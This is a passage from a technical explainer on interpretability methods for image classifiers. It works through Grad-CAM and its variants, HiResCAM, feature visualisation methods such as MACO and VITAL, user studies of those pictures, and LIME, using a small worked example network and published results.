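Rescaling also hides the size of the score. Selvaraju and colleagues made a barely visible change to a photograph of a cat and a dog that made VGG-16 give "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the right animals. They present this as robustness to such changes. It also means that a map can show a bright, well-placed patch for a class to which the network gives almost no probability, so a heatmap should always appear next to the score it explains.

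Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to examine a VGG-16 they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. They had trained it on 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached only 82 per cent accuracy on new images. The maps centred on faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. A count of the training images supported this, since 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same and retrained the network, which then reached 90 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps alone couldn't have established that the network was using gender, because they showed only where in the image it found its evidence.

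### What one cell covers

ResNet-50's maps are 7 × 7, so the smooth outlines that appear when they are enlarged to the size of the photograph come from interpolation, not from the network.

If the object is smaller than a cell of the map, no choice of weights can locate it within that cell. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) argue on geometric grounds that localisation becomes unreliable when the object covers fewer than about four cells. They tested this on brain scans, with a final map of 8 × 8 cells. Pituitary tumours covered 0.90 of a cell on average, and the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in 1.3 per cent of scans. Meningiomas covered 2.98 cells, and the peak fell inside them in 46.9 per cent. But gliomas covered 2.47 cells and reached only 9.4 per cent, so size is not the only factor. They suggest that the classifier may detect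 gliomas partly from changes in the surrounding tissue, in which case a map that correctly showed the classifier's evidence would miss the tumour.

Grad-CAM also works on earlier layers, which have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps located objects worse the shallower the layer. Zhou and colleagues instead removed GoogLeNet's last layers, which increased the grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. The resulting network located objects better, even though it classified them slightly worse.

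A cell also depends on more of the image than the square it is drawn over. In the five-pixel network, erasing the bright bar on the left (pixels 2 and 3) lowers the score from 1.5 to 1, while erasing the dim pixel on the right (pixel 5) lowers it to 0, even though the CAM gives the left cell twice the value of the right one. Pixel 3 lies in the receptive fields of both cells, so erasing the bar changes both values in the CAM, from (2, 1) to (0, 2). The left cell loses its evidence for the class, but the right cell loses some evidence against it.

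Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that shows how large this effect can be. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows, and permanently zeroed all the weights connecting the lowest nine rows to the rest of the network. This would hide the bottom 64 per cent of the image if each cell depended only on the patch beneath it, but it hides only the bottom 24 per cent, because the top five rows, which are drawn over the upper 80 pixels, can receive information from the upper 170. Influence falls off towards the edge of a receptive field, so the highlighted square is still a reasonable first guess at where the evidence lies, though the evidence can extend beyond its border.

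### Evidence against a class

The final ReLU in Grad-CAM sets negative values of the weighted sum to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because negative values probably belong to other objects in the image. Without it, their top-1 localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. The ReLU is sensible for finding an object, but it means the score can no longer be recovered from the map. Erasing pixel 5 in the five-pixel image gives a CAM of (2, −2) and a score of 0. After a ReLU, the map is (2, 0), which shows only the evidence for the class and hides the equal evidence against it.

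To recover the missing part, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging them. The resulting map highlights regions whose removal should raise the class score. For the image without pixel 5, it gives (0, 1) and correctly marks the right cell. For the original image, it gives (0, 0), even though erasing pixel 3 doubles the score. In the left cell, A contributes 6 and B contributes −4. Their sum is positive, so neither version of the map shows B's contribution. Separate maps for the positive and negative class weights would show it, because A and B would not be added together before the ReLU.

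### Gradient averaging and HiResCAM

Averaging the gradients loses nothing when they are the same at every position. In a network without global average pooling, the gradient can differ between positions and may be zero at some of them. Draelos and Carin point out that Grad-CAM multiplies a whole feature map by one number, which rescales the map and flips its sign if the number is negative, but leaves its pattern unchanged. If the network doesn't use the left half of a feature map, that half still appears in the explanation, in proportion to how strongly the feature fired there.

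We can see this by changing the last step of the five-pixel network. Suppose it has no averaging and gives each cell its own class weight. The left and right cells have weights 0 and 3 in A, and 0 and −1 in B. The score is then 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. The average weights are still 1.5 and −0.5, so Grad-CAM gives (1, 0.5) as before, with its peak on the left cell, which has no effect on the score.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

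H(i, j) = Σ_k A_k(i, j) · ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

| | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| A: value × gradient | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| B: value × gradient | 4 × 0 = 0 | 2 × (−1) = −2 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.5 |

Draelos and Carin prove that the HiResCAM values add up to the score, apart from the bias, for every network that ends in one fully connected layer after its last convolution. The gradients in such a network are the layer's weights, so the HiResCAM values are the terms that the network adds up. With global average pooling, HiResCAM reduces to the CAM, as Grad-CAM does. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as the original AlexNet and VGG, neither method has a guarantee. The guarantee also applies to cells in the last feature maps, not to pixels, so the points above about receptive fields hold for HiResCAM as well.

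The problem also occurs after real training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a masked network on ImageNet to a top-5 accuracy of 87.0 per cent, and its Grad-CAM maps still highlighted places in the part of the image that cannot affect its output. To test this systematically, they made images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the hidden part. CAM methods often marked the hidden part. HiResCAM is the exception among the variants they describe mathematically, because it does not apply one coefficient to a whole map.

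They also prove that in an untrained network with one convolutional layer, random weights, a hidden lower half and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the hidden half. This is weaker evidence than the result from the trained network, because with random weights the sum before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive at any position. The average is above zero only because the ReLU removes the negative cases.

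People may still prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from a ResNet-34 variant without average pooling. For most classes, workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be larger and more focused on the labelled object than the HiResCAM highlight. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM highlight as the larger in 71 per cent of answers and the HiResCAM highlight in 14 per cent. A larger highlight covers more of the dog, which is useful for cutting out objects, but it can mislead someone who wants to know which parts of the image the network used. In two chest scan examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

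### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, make a seemingly opposite complaint, that Grad-CAM covers too little. It can miss some of the dogs in a picture with several, or show only part of a snake. They explain this using three feature maps of 80 cells each, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells. If the gradient is 1 at the active cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's average gradients are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the features that occupy little space contribute almost nothing to the sum.

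Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones. In the example, dividing by the number of active cells gives all three maps a weight of 1, so every part of the object is equally bright. For real networks, the method derives the weighting from higher derivatives of the exponential of the class score, which still takes one backward pass. The example depends on the gradients being zero where the feature is absent. With global average pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell, active or not, so a map's weight does not depend on how much space the feature occupies.

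The two complaints are compatible because Chattopadhyay and colleagues want the map to cover the object, while Draelos and Carin want it to cover what the network used, which may be only the dog's head.

Much of the mathematics in Grad-CAM++ may be unnecessary. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) criticises the derivation as poorly justified and numerically unstable, and finds that dropping negative gradients from Grad-CAM's average gives nearly the same maps. Dropping them discards evidence against the class, as the deconvnet's backward ReLU also does. In the five-pixel network, B has only negative gradients, so its weight is zero and the map is a multiple of A's, (2, 1). If B's class weight were −10, the CAM would be (−34, −17), which is blank after a ReLU, but the Grad-CAM++ map would still have the pattern (2, 1).

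### A large family

By 2026 there were dozens of variants. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose or analyse such methods. Nearly all the methods compute a weighted sum of feature maps, usually followed by a ReLU, and differ mainly in how they choose the weights and which layer they use. Score-CAM, for instance, needs no gradients. It masks the image with each enlarged feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight, which takes one pass through the network per map. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) argues that gradient-based maps are sharp but noisy and incomplete, while masking-based maps cover the object but blur its boundaries. Newer methods combine several layers, compare a class with a similar one, or adapt the idea to transformers, which divide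 an image into patches and lack the usual convolutional feature maps. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot be put in a single ranking, partly because papers test them in incompatible ways.

The choice of variant can change which region the map highlights. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) applies five variants to the same network and the same chest X-ray of a patient with an enlarged heart. Some maps partly cover the area near the heart, while others highlight the lungs or the edge of the image. Only the method varies, so the differences must come from the methods, although the comparison covers a single X-ray.

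Some variants barely depend on the classifier. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the trained weights in the final part of the classifier with random ones, the Eigen-CAM maps hardly changed. Eigen-CAM shows the first principal component of the feature maps, which is their dominant pattern. It never uses a class score, so it can only show what stands out in the network's representation of the image. In the five-pixel network, the dominant pattern is (2, 1) whatever the class weights are, and it matches the CAM only by coincidence. LayerCAM uses gradients, but it was also largely insensitive to the classifier's weights. Yet on the brain scans its peak fell inside the tumour in 30.73 per cent of cases, more often than for any of the seven other existing methods compared. A map can therefore highlight the right object without explaining much about why the network chose the label.

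## Neuron visualisation: synthesising what a unit responds to

Neuron visualisation, also known as feature visualisation or activation maximisation, generates an image of the pattern a unit responds to, which a heatmap cannot show. A program starts from random pixels and changes them to make the chosen unit's activation as high as possible.

### The optimisation problem

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, treated this as a search for the best input. Let h(x) be the activation of a unit for the input x, with the network's weights fixed. They look for

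x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is the average of ‖x‖ over the training examples. Some limit of this kind is necessary. In the five-pixel network, doubling every pixel doubles the class score, so without a limit there would be no best input.

For a first-layer unit, the answer is proportional to the filter itself. Higher units have no such formula, so the program uses gradient ascent:

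1. Fill the image with random values.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Add a small multiple of this gradient to the image.
4. Rescale the image to the permitted size, and return to step 2 until the activation stops rising.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on small, non-convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting points per unit, and most runs ended with roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a unit in the third layer could easily have many separate peaks in its activation.

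In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to the class scores of a large convolutional network. They replaced the fixed size with a penalty, so that the program maximises

S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S is the class score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many later methods keep this form and change the penalty.

### The best inputs for the five-pixel network

Suppose the pixels can range from 0 to 3. We can start from the usual image instead of random values, add the whole gradient at each step, and cut off anything outside the range:

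| Step | Pixels | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 2, 2, 0, 1) | 1.5 |
| 1 | (0, 3, 1, 0, 2.5) | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 0.5, 0, 3) | 5.75 |
| 3 | (0, 3, 0, 0, 3) | 6 |

No input can score higher than 6. The rise from one pixel to the next never exceeds the sum of their values, so B's pooled value is always at least as large as A's. If A's pooled value on one side is a, that side adds at most 1.5a − 0.5a = a to the score, and a cannot exceed 3.

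But other inputs also score 6. Starting from (1, 2, 0, 2, 1), which also scores 1.5, the same procedure leads to (0, 3, 0, 3, 0). The input (p, 0, 3, 0, 3) also scores 6 for any p from 0 to 3. A picture of this last solution has to show some brightness for pixel 1, although that brightness doesn't affect the score.

The search can also stop too early. Starting from (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), it ends at (0, 0, 0, 0, 3) with a score of 3, because both filters output zero on the dark left side and the gradient there is also zero.

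All these solutions show thin bright lines, which describe the class fairly well. Filter B is easier to misread because its mean reaches its maximum of 6 both when all five pixels are bright and for (3, 3, 0, 3, 3). The second input could suggest that B detects pairs of bars.

### Why the plain method produces noise

In a large network, plain gradient ascent produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. They do not fully understand where the patterns come from, but think pooling and strided convolutions play an important part because these operations produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Even in the five-pixel network, the gradient for the usual image changes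 sign three times along the row.

The remedies, called regularisers, steer the search towards images that look more natural in some respect. A size penalty like that of Simonyan and colleagues discourages extreme pixel values, and a smoothness penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step also smooths it. Random transformations shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes can build up. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularisers and obtained clearer pictures than earlier versions of the method.

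The next table shows the results of applying three of these remedies to the five-pixel network. The size penalty subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the squared pixels, and the smoothness penalty subtracts 0.6 times the sum of the differences between neighbours. The last column gives the average score over three positions of the image (unmoved, one pixel to the left and one pixel to the right), with a dark pixel filling the gap after each move.

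| Pixels | Plain score | With size penalty | With smoothness penalty | Average over shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 0, 0, 3) | 6 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| (0, 3, 0, 3, 0) | 6 | 4.2 | −1.2 | 4.5 |
| (3, 0, 3, 0, 3) | 6 | 3.3 | −1.2 | 6 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 3) | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2 |

Each remedy favours a different picture of the same class. The size penalty favours two lines and removes the superfluous third. The smoothness penalty favours a single line, because it penalises every edge. Olah and colleagues warn that smoothing suppresses genuine edges along with the noise. Random shifts favour three stripes, because two lines remain in the right places wherever the image moves. Someone who saw only the three stripes might think the class required a repeating pattern.

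Olah and colleagues also changed how the program represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry large areas of light and dark to fine ones that carry detail. Their program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, scaled so that the search no longer favours the fine waves, and separates the colour channels in a similar way. This Fourier parameterisation does not change which images are best, but it changes the path of the search and so which of many peaks it reaches. They combined it with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and small changes of size, over 2560 steps. They could not tell whether the new representation only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

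A stronger remedy is to train a second network, a generator, to produce realistic images, and then search only among its outputs. The results look the most like photographs, but they are harder to interpret because a realistic detail may come from the generator rather than the unit. For example, if a unit responds only to dogs' ears, a generator trained on photographs could add the rest of the head.

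### MACO and VITAL

The Fourier method worked well on GoogLeNet but poorly on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the Fourier method's pictures for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs. Their method, MACO, fixes each wave's strength at its average in ImageNet photographs and changes only the phase (the position of the crests), which is enough to draw outlines.

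Fel and colleagues tested whether other classifiers recognised the class in pictures made for a ResNet. VGG-16 recognised it in 90 per cent of the MACO pictures and 20 per cent of the Fourier ones. But more natural pictures do not necessarily activate the unit more strongly. On another network, the class score averaged about 5 with MACO's random crops and added noise, and nearly 12 without them. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may rely on features that don't look natural, which a method that enforces natural statistics could hide.

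Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) abandon maximisation in *VITAL*, arguing that existing methods, including MACO, produce repetitive patterns and irrelevant features. VITAL starts from 50 reference images, either photographs of a class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most. It runs these through the network and records the activations of each channel in several layers. It then sorts each channel's values by size, averages the sorted lists over the reference images, and adjusts a synthetic image until its sorted values match the averages.

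Sorting the activations discards their positions, so the synthetic image must contain the right amount of each feature, but the features can appear anywhere. A pattern repeated across the whole image would produce too many high values. For hidden units, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit. Without this weighting, the picture for a unit that detects beaks might be full of grass, because birds often stand on grass.

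| Pictures made for ResNet-50 | Recognised by ResNet-50 (%) | Recognised by CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 |

CLIP is a separate network trained on images and captions, so its results suggest that VITAL's pictures contain features recognisable outside the network they were made for. But VITAL has an advantage here because it copies statistics from photographs of the right class. Its pictures partly summarise those photographs and may contain typical features of the class that the network's score hardly depends on. Görgün and colleagues also report that complex scenes, such as those with ambulances or vacuum cleaners, are hard to recognise, and that a Persian cat came out with an unrealistic structure.

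### The photographs that activate a unit most

A much simpler way to study a unit is to rank a large collection of photographs by how strongly they activate it and look at the top ones, as Zeiler and Fergus did alongside deconvolution. Because these are real photographs, they need no regulariser to look natural. The ranking also provides images that activate the unit only moderately, which a search for the maximum does not.

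Their main weakness is that a photograph contains many things at once. Suppose a collection had only two images, the usual (0, 2, 2, 0, 1) and the evenly bright (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), which scores −4. The usual image would come first, and a viewer could take its most prominent feature, a bar two pixels wide, for the ideal pattern, although a bar of one pixel would double the score. A collection also cannot show a pattern that none of its images contains. This is one reason to try neuron visualisation when searching for planted triggers, which are features deliberately tied to a wrong answer in training.

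Synthetic pictures and top-activating photographs can correct each other. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in GoogLeNet whose synthetic picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They then optimised several pictures together while rewarding differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. The top-activating photographs supported this, since they included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, rewarding differences can also add unrelated details to the pictures.

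### Can people use the pictures to predict a unit?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method with the photographs that produce the highest activations. Participants saw examples of what activates a GoogLeNet feature map most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, a task in which guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

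In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 92 per cent with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In the second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 91 per cent with photographs. With only one example instead of the full set, the figures were 64 and 73 per cent. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units hand-picked for clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

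Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that testing on photographs is appropriate because people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. Still, a participant could succeed by matching the general look of two photographs without knowing which part of them the unit responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that makes this harder. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. There were 50 crowdsourced participants in each of five groups:

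| Examples shown | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Synthetic pictures | 67 |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66–67 |

Synthetic pictures helped, but no more than photographs did. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, a rule that needs no examples, was right about 63 per cent of the time. The two lead researchers, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants, so lack of effort does not explain the low scores. The square patches may partly explain them, since a patch of fixed size cannot isolate a small feature. The two studies found no advantage for synthetic pictures over photographs, even in a task designed to reveal one.

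Both studies used the 2017 method on one network. Fel and colleagues ran a similar patch test with MACO on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, which left 174. Each person saw Fourier pictures, MACO pictures, MACO pictures with unimportant areas faded out, or no pictures, and answered 57 questions about units for 19 ImageNet classes.

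The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with plain MACO pictures as with none, and twice as high with the faded version. Both versions also worked better than the Fourier pictures, which did not help significantly. Participants found the ViT hardest to predict. The doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) uses MACO to supplement heatmaps.

This result shows that better regularisation can make the pictures more useful, but the test had no group that saw real photographs, so it doesn't overturn the earlier comparison. The units were also class outputs, so a participant who recognised a llama in the picture only had to choose the copy with more of the llama visible. The word "llama" might have helped as much as the picture. People most need pictures for hidden units, which have no label.

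Görgün and colleagues included hidden units in their study. They asked 58 participants to rate how well pictures matched a class name, rate how well pictures of hidden units matched image crops that strongly activate those units, and describe other pictures in their own words. VITAL received far more high ratings than the other methods in the first two tasks. In the third, the median similarity between the descriptions and the true class names, as measured by a language model, was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL. These tasks measure whether people recognise what a picture shows, not whether it accurately represents what the unit responds to. The second task also compares VITAL's pictures with the kind of images it was designed to match. Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test modelled on the patch studies, and VITAL again did best.

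### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Olah and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Units that respond to several different kinds of things are called polysemantic, and they are a particular problem for a method that searches for a maximum. If a unit reaches an activation of 10 for cat faces and 9 for cars, a successful search would produce a cat, with no sign of the cars. A search from a different starting point might produce a car, or a mixture that resembles neither. Top-activating photographs are more likely to reveal both, provided the viewer looks at enough of them.

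One remedy is to make a separate picture for each meaning. Görgün and colleagues sort the patches that activate a unit into groups of similar ones and use each group as its own set of reference images. Another remedy is to visualise a direction, which is a weighted sum of many units, instead of a single unit. The direction takes the place of h(x) in the optimisation problem, and gradient ascent works in the same way. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often gave interpretable pictures, though less often than single units. This agrees with Bau and colleagues' finding that random mixtures of units match fewer concepts.

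A common explanation for polysemantic units is that a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a longer list of values, only a few of which can be active at once. Each value corresponds to a direction in the layer, ideally one with a single meaning. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They split some polysemantic units into features with clearer meanings and uncovered curve detectors that were not apparent from single units. Neuron visualisation can then show what activates a direction, but the pictures still depend on the regulariser.

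### Does the network process the pictures like photographs?

A synthetic picture can activate a unit through different processing in the network than a photograph would. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked for this in InceptionV1. They used Olah and colleagues' method to make pictures for the network's class outputs, then compared the activations these pictures produced in each layer with those produced by photographs. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

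In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between a class's synthetic pictures and its photographs was close to 0. A picture made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of aeroplanes as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

Some difference in the early layers is expected because synthetic pictures have unusual colours and textures. The low similarity in the middle layers is more serious, since many units there are supposed to detect parts of objects. The check covers only one method, and only for class outputs. VITAL would probably score better because it directly fits the activations in intermediate layers, but for the same reason a good score would be weaker evidence in its favour.

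Geirhos and colleagues also consider a perfect visualisation, which would show exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. They prove that, for neural networks in general, this information cannot guarantee that we can predict the unit's activation on a new input better than by always guessing halfway between the two extremes, or that we can tell which extreme the new activation is closer to.

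The second limit applies even to a weighted sum of two pixels. Suppose one unit computes 10a + b and another computes a + 10b, where a and b are pixel values between 0 and 3. Both units have their maximum of 33 at (3, 3) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But for the input (3, 0), the first unit gives 30 and the second gives 3. The visualisations show that both pixels raise the activation, but not how much each one does.

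These proofs concern guarantees over a whole class of possible functions, and trained networks may be more predictable than the worst case. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study predicted activations well above chance from synthetic pictures. But the proofs do mean that a convincing picture cannot by itself establish how a unit behaves on other inputs. Someone who controls a network can also manipulate such pictures while leaving the network's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using neuron visualisation to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, including real images from the dataset.

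## LIME: explaining one prediction from the outside

Unlike the other three families, LIME needs only the classifier's scores. It is easiest to understand as an extension of occlusion, which covers one region of an image at a time.

### Occlusion

Let f(x) be the classifier's score for an image x. Occlusion covers a region R, runs the altered image through the classifier and records the drop in the score:

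drop(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Repeating this for many regions gives a heatmap. Zeiler and Fergus did this with their moving grey square. In the five-pixel network, with zero as the cover, the drop is 0.5 for pixels 1–3 and 1.5 for pixels 4–5.

Occlusion can miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for any photograph with a dog in it, and a photograph contains two dogs. Covering either dog leaves the output at 1, so neither appears to matter. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) found the same problem with text classifiers in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. Removing words one at a time did poorly at finding the words a decision tree relied on, because a single removal often had no effect.

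The user also has to decide what to put in the gap. Black is a common choice, but *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite images, points out a difficulty that also applies to LIME: zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image, and near-infrared bands always contain some radiation.

### The algorithm

LIME switches off many regions at once, in random combinations:

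1. A segmentation program divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
2. LIME makes altered copies of the image by switching random sets of patches off, which means painting over them with a fill such as grey. For each copy, a list z of ones and zeros records which patches are on.
3. The classifier scores every copy.
4. LIME gives each copy a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²), where D(z) is the copy's distance from the original image. This weighting function is called the kernel, and σ is its width. Copies close to the original count for more.
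5. LIME fits a linear model, g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d, to the scores. The coefficient β_j estimates how much patch j adds to the score.
6. The display highlights the patches with the largest positive coefficients.

The linear model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the classifier. Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the classifier's score for copy z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any model with more than K non-zero coefficients. They approximate the solution by choosing K patches with lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fitting those K by ordinary least squares.

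The software that most people use works somewhat differently. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), by default it makes 1000 copies of the image and gives each patch in each copy a 50% chance of being filled with its own mean colour. Instead of lasso, it uses ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients a little but keeps every patch. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) describes LIME as filling patches with zeros, while the 2016 paper greys them out. Results published under the name LIME may therefore come from different procedures.

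### The guitar and the huskies

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. They ran LIME separately for each label, with K = 10. The patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar, so the mistake seemed reasonable.

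They also trained a bad classifier on purpose, using 20 photographs picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions, including a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". They said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

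| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. But the number who mentioned snow more than doubled, so the highlighted patches probably helped. Snow also suits LIME because it fills separate patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME could not explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because switching patches on and off cannot isolate a tint that covers the whole image.

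### Two patches by hand

For the five-pixel image (0, 2, 2, 0, 1), let superpixel P be pixels 1–3 and superpixel Q pixels 4–5. There are only four combinations, so we can use them all, with equal weights. Each coefficient is then the average score with the patch on minus the average score with it off. If "off" means 0, the coefficient of P is (1.5 + 0)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.25. The table also shows the results for two other fills:

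| Fill | Both on | P only | Q only | Neither | Coefficient of P | Coefficient of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mean of the patch | 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −2.25 | 2 | 1.75 |

With a fill of 0, P hardly matters. With a fill of 1, it is nearly as important as Q, and with the mean fill, the software's default, it is more important than Q. The network, image and patches are the same in all three rows.

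A coefficient measures a patch's effect relative to whatever replaces it. Pixel 4 is already 0, so a fill of 0 changes only pixel 5 in Q, and the coefficient of 1.25 measures the effect of pixel 5 being bright. A fill of 1 changes only pixel 4, because pixel 5 is already 1, so the coefficient of 2 measures the effect of pixel 4 being dark. A heatmap would highlight Q for unrelated reasons in the two cases.

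### What LIME converges to

LIME's random copies make its coefficients vary from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that they settle down as the number of copies grows, and they derive a formula for the limit. It is simplest for a very wide kernel, which gives all copies the same weight:

β_j = 2 × (average score with patch j on − average score over all copies)

For P with a fill of 0, this is 2 × (0.75 − 0.625) = 0.25, as before.

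They also prove that if a score is the sum of two parts, its limiting LIME coefficients are the sums of the coefficients for the parts. In the five-pixel network with a fill of 0, filter A's part of the score gives P a coefficient of 3, and filter B's part gives it −2.75. P's total is only 0.25 because these two large effects almost cancel, and someone who sees only the final score cannot separate them.

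If the classifier is a weighted sum of pixels, the limit of LIME's coefficient for a patch is the sum of weight × (pixel value − fill value) over the patch's pixels, regardless of the kernel width. This is a sensible answer, but it is zero for any patch where the fill matches the image.

Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. When the shape spans p patches and LIME uses a wide kernel and a black fill, each of those patches gets about 1/2^(p−1), even one that contains only a sliver of the shape.

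When the classifier needs a shape that is spread over two patches, LIME gives each patch a coefficient of 0.5. By the formula above, it also gives each patch 0.5 when the image contains two dogs and either one is enough. LIME's coefficients therefore cannot show whether the classifier needs both patches or just one. Occlusion can, because hiding either patch lowers the score by 1 in the first case and does not change it in the second.

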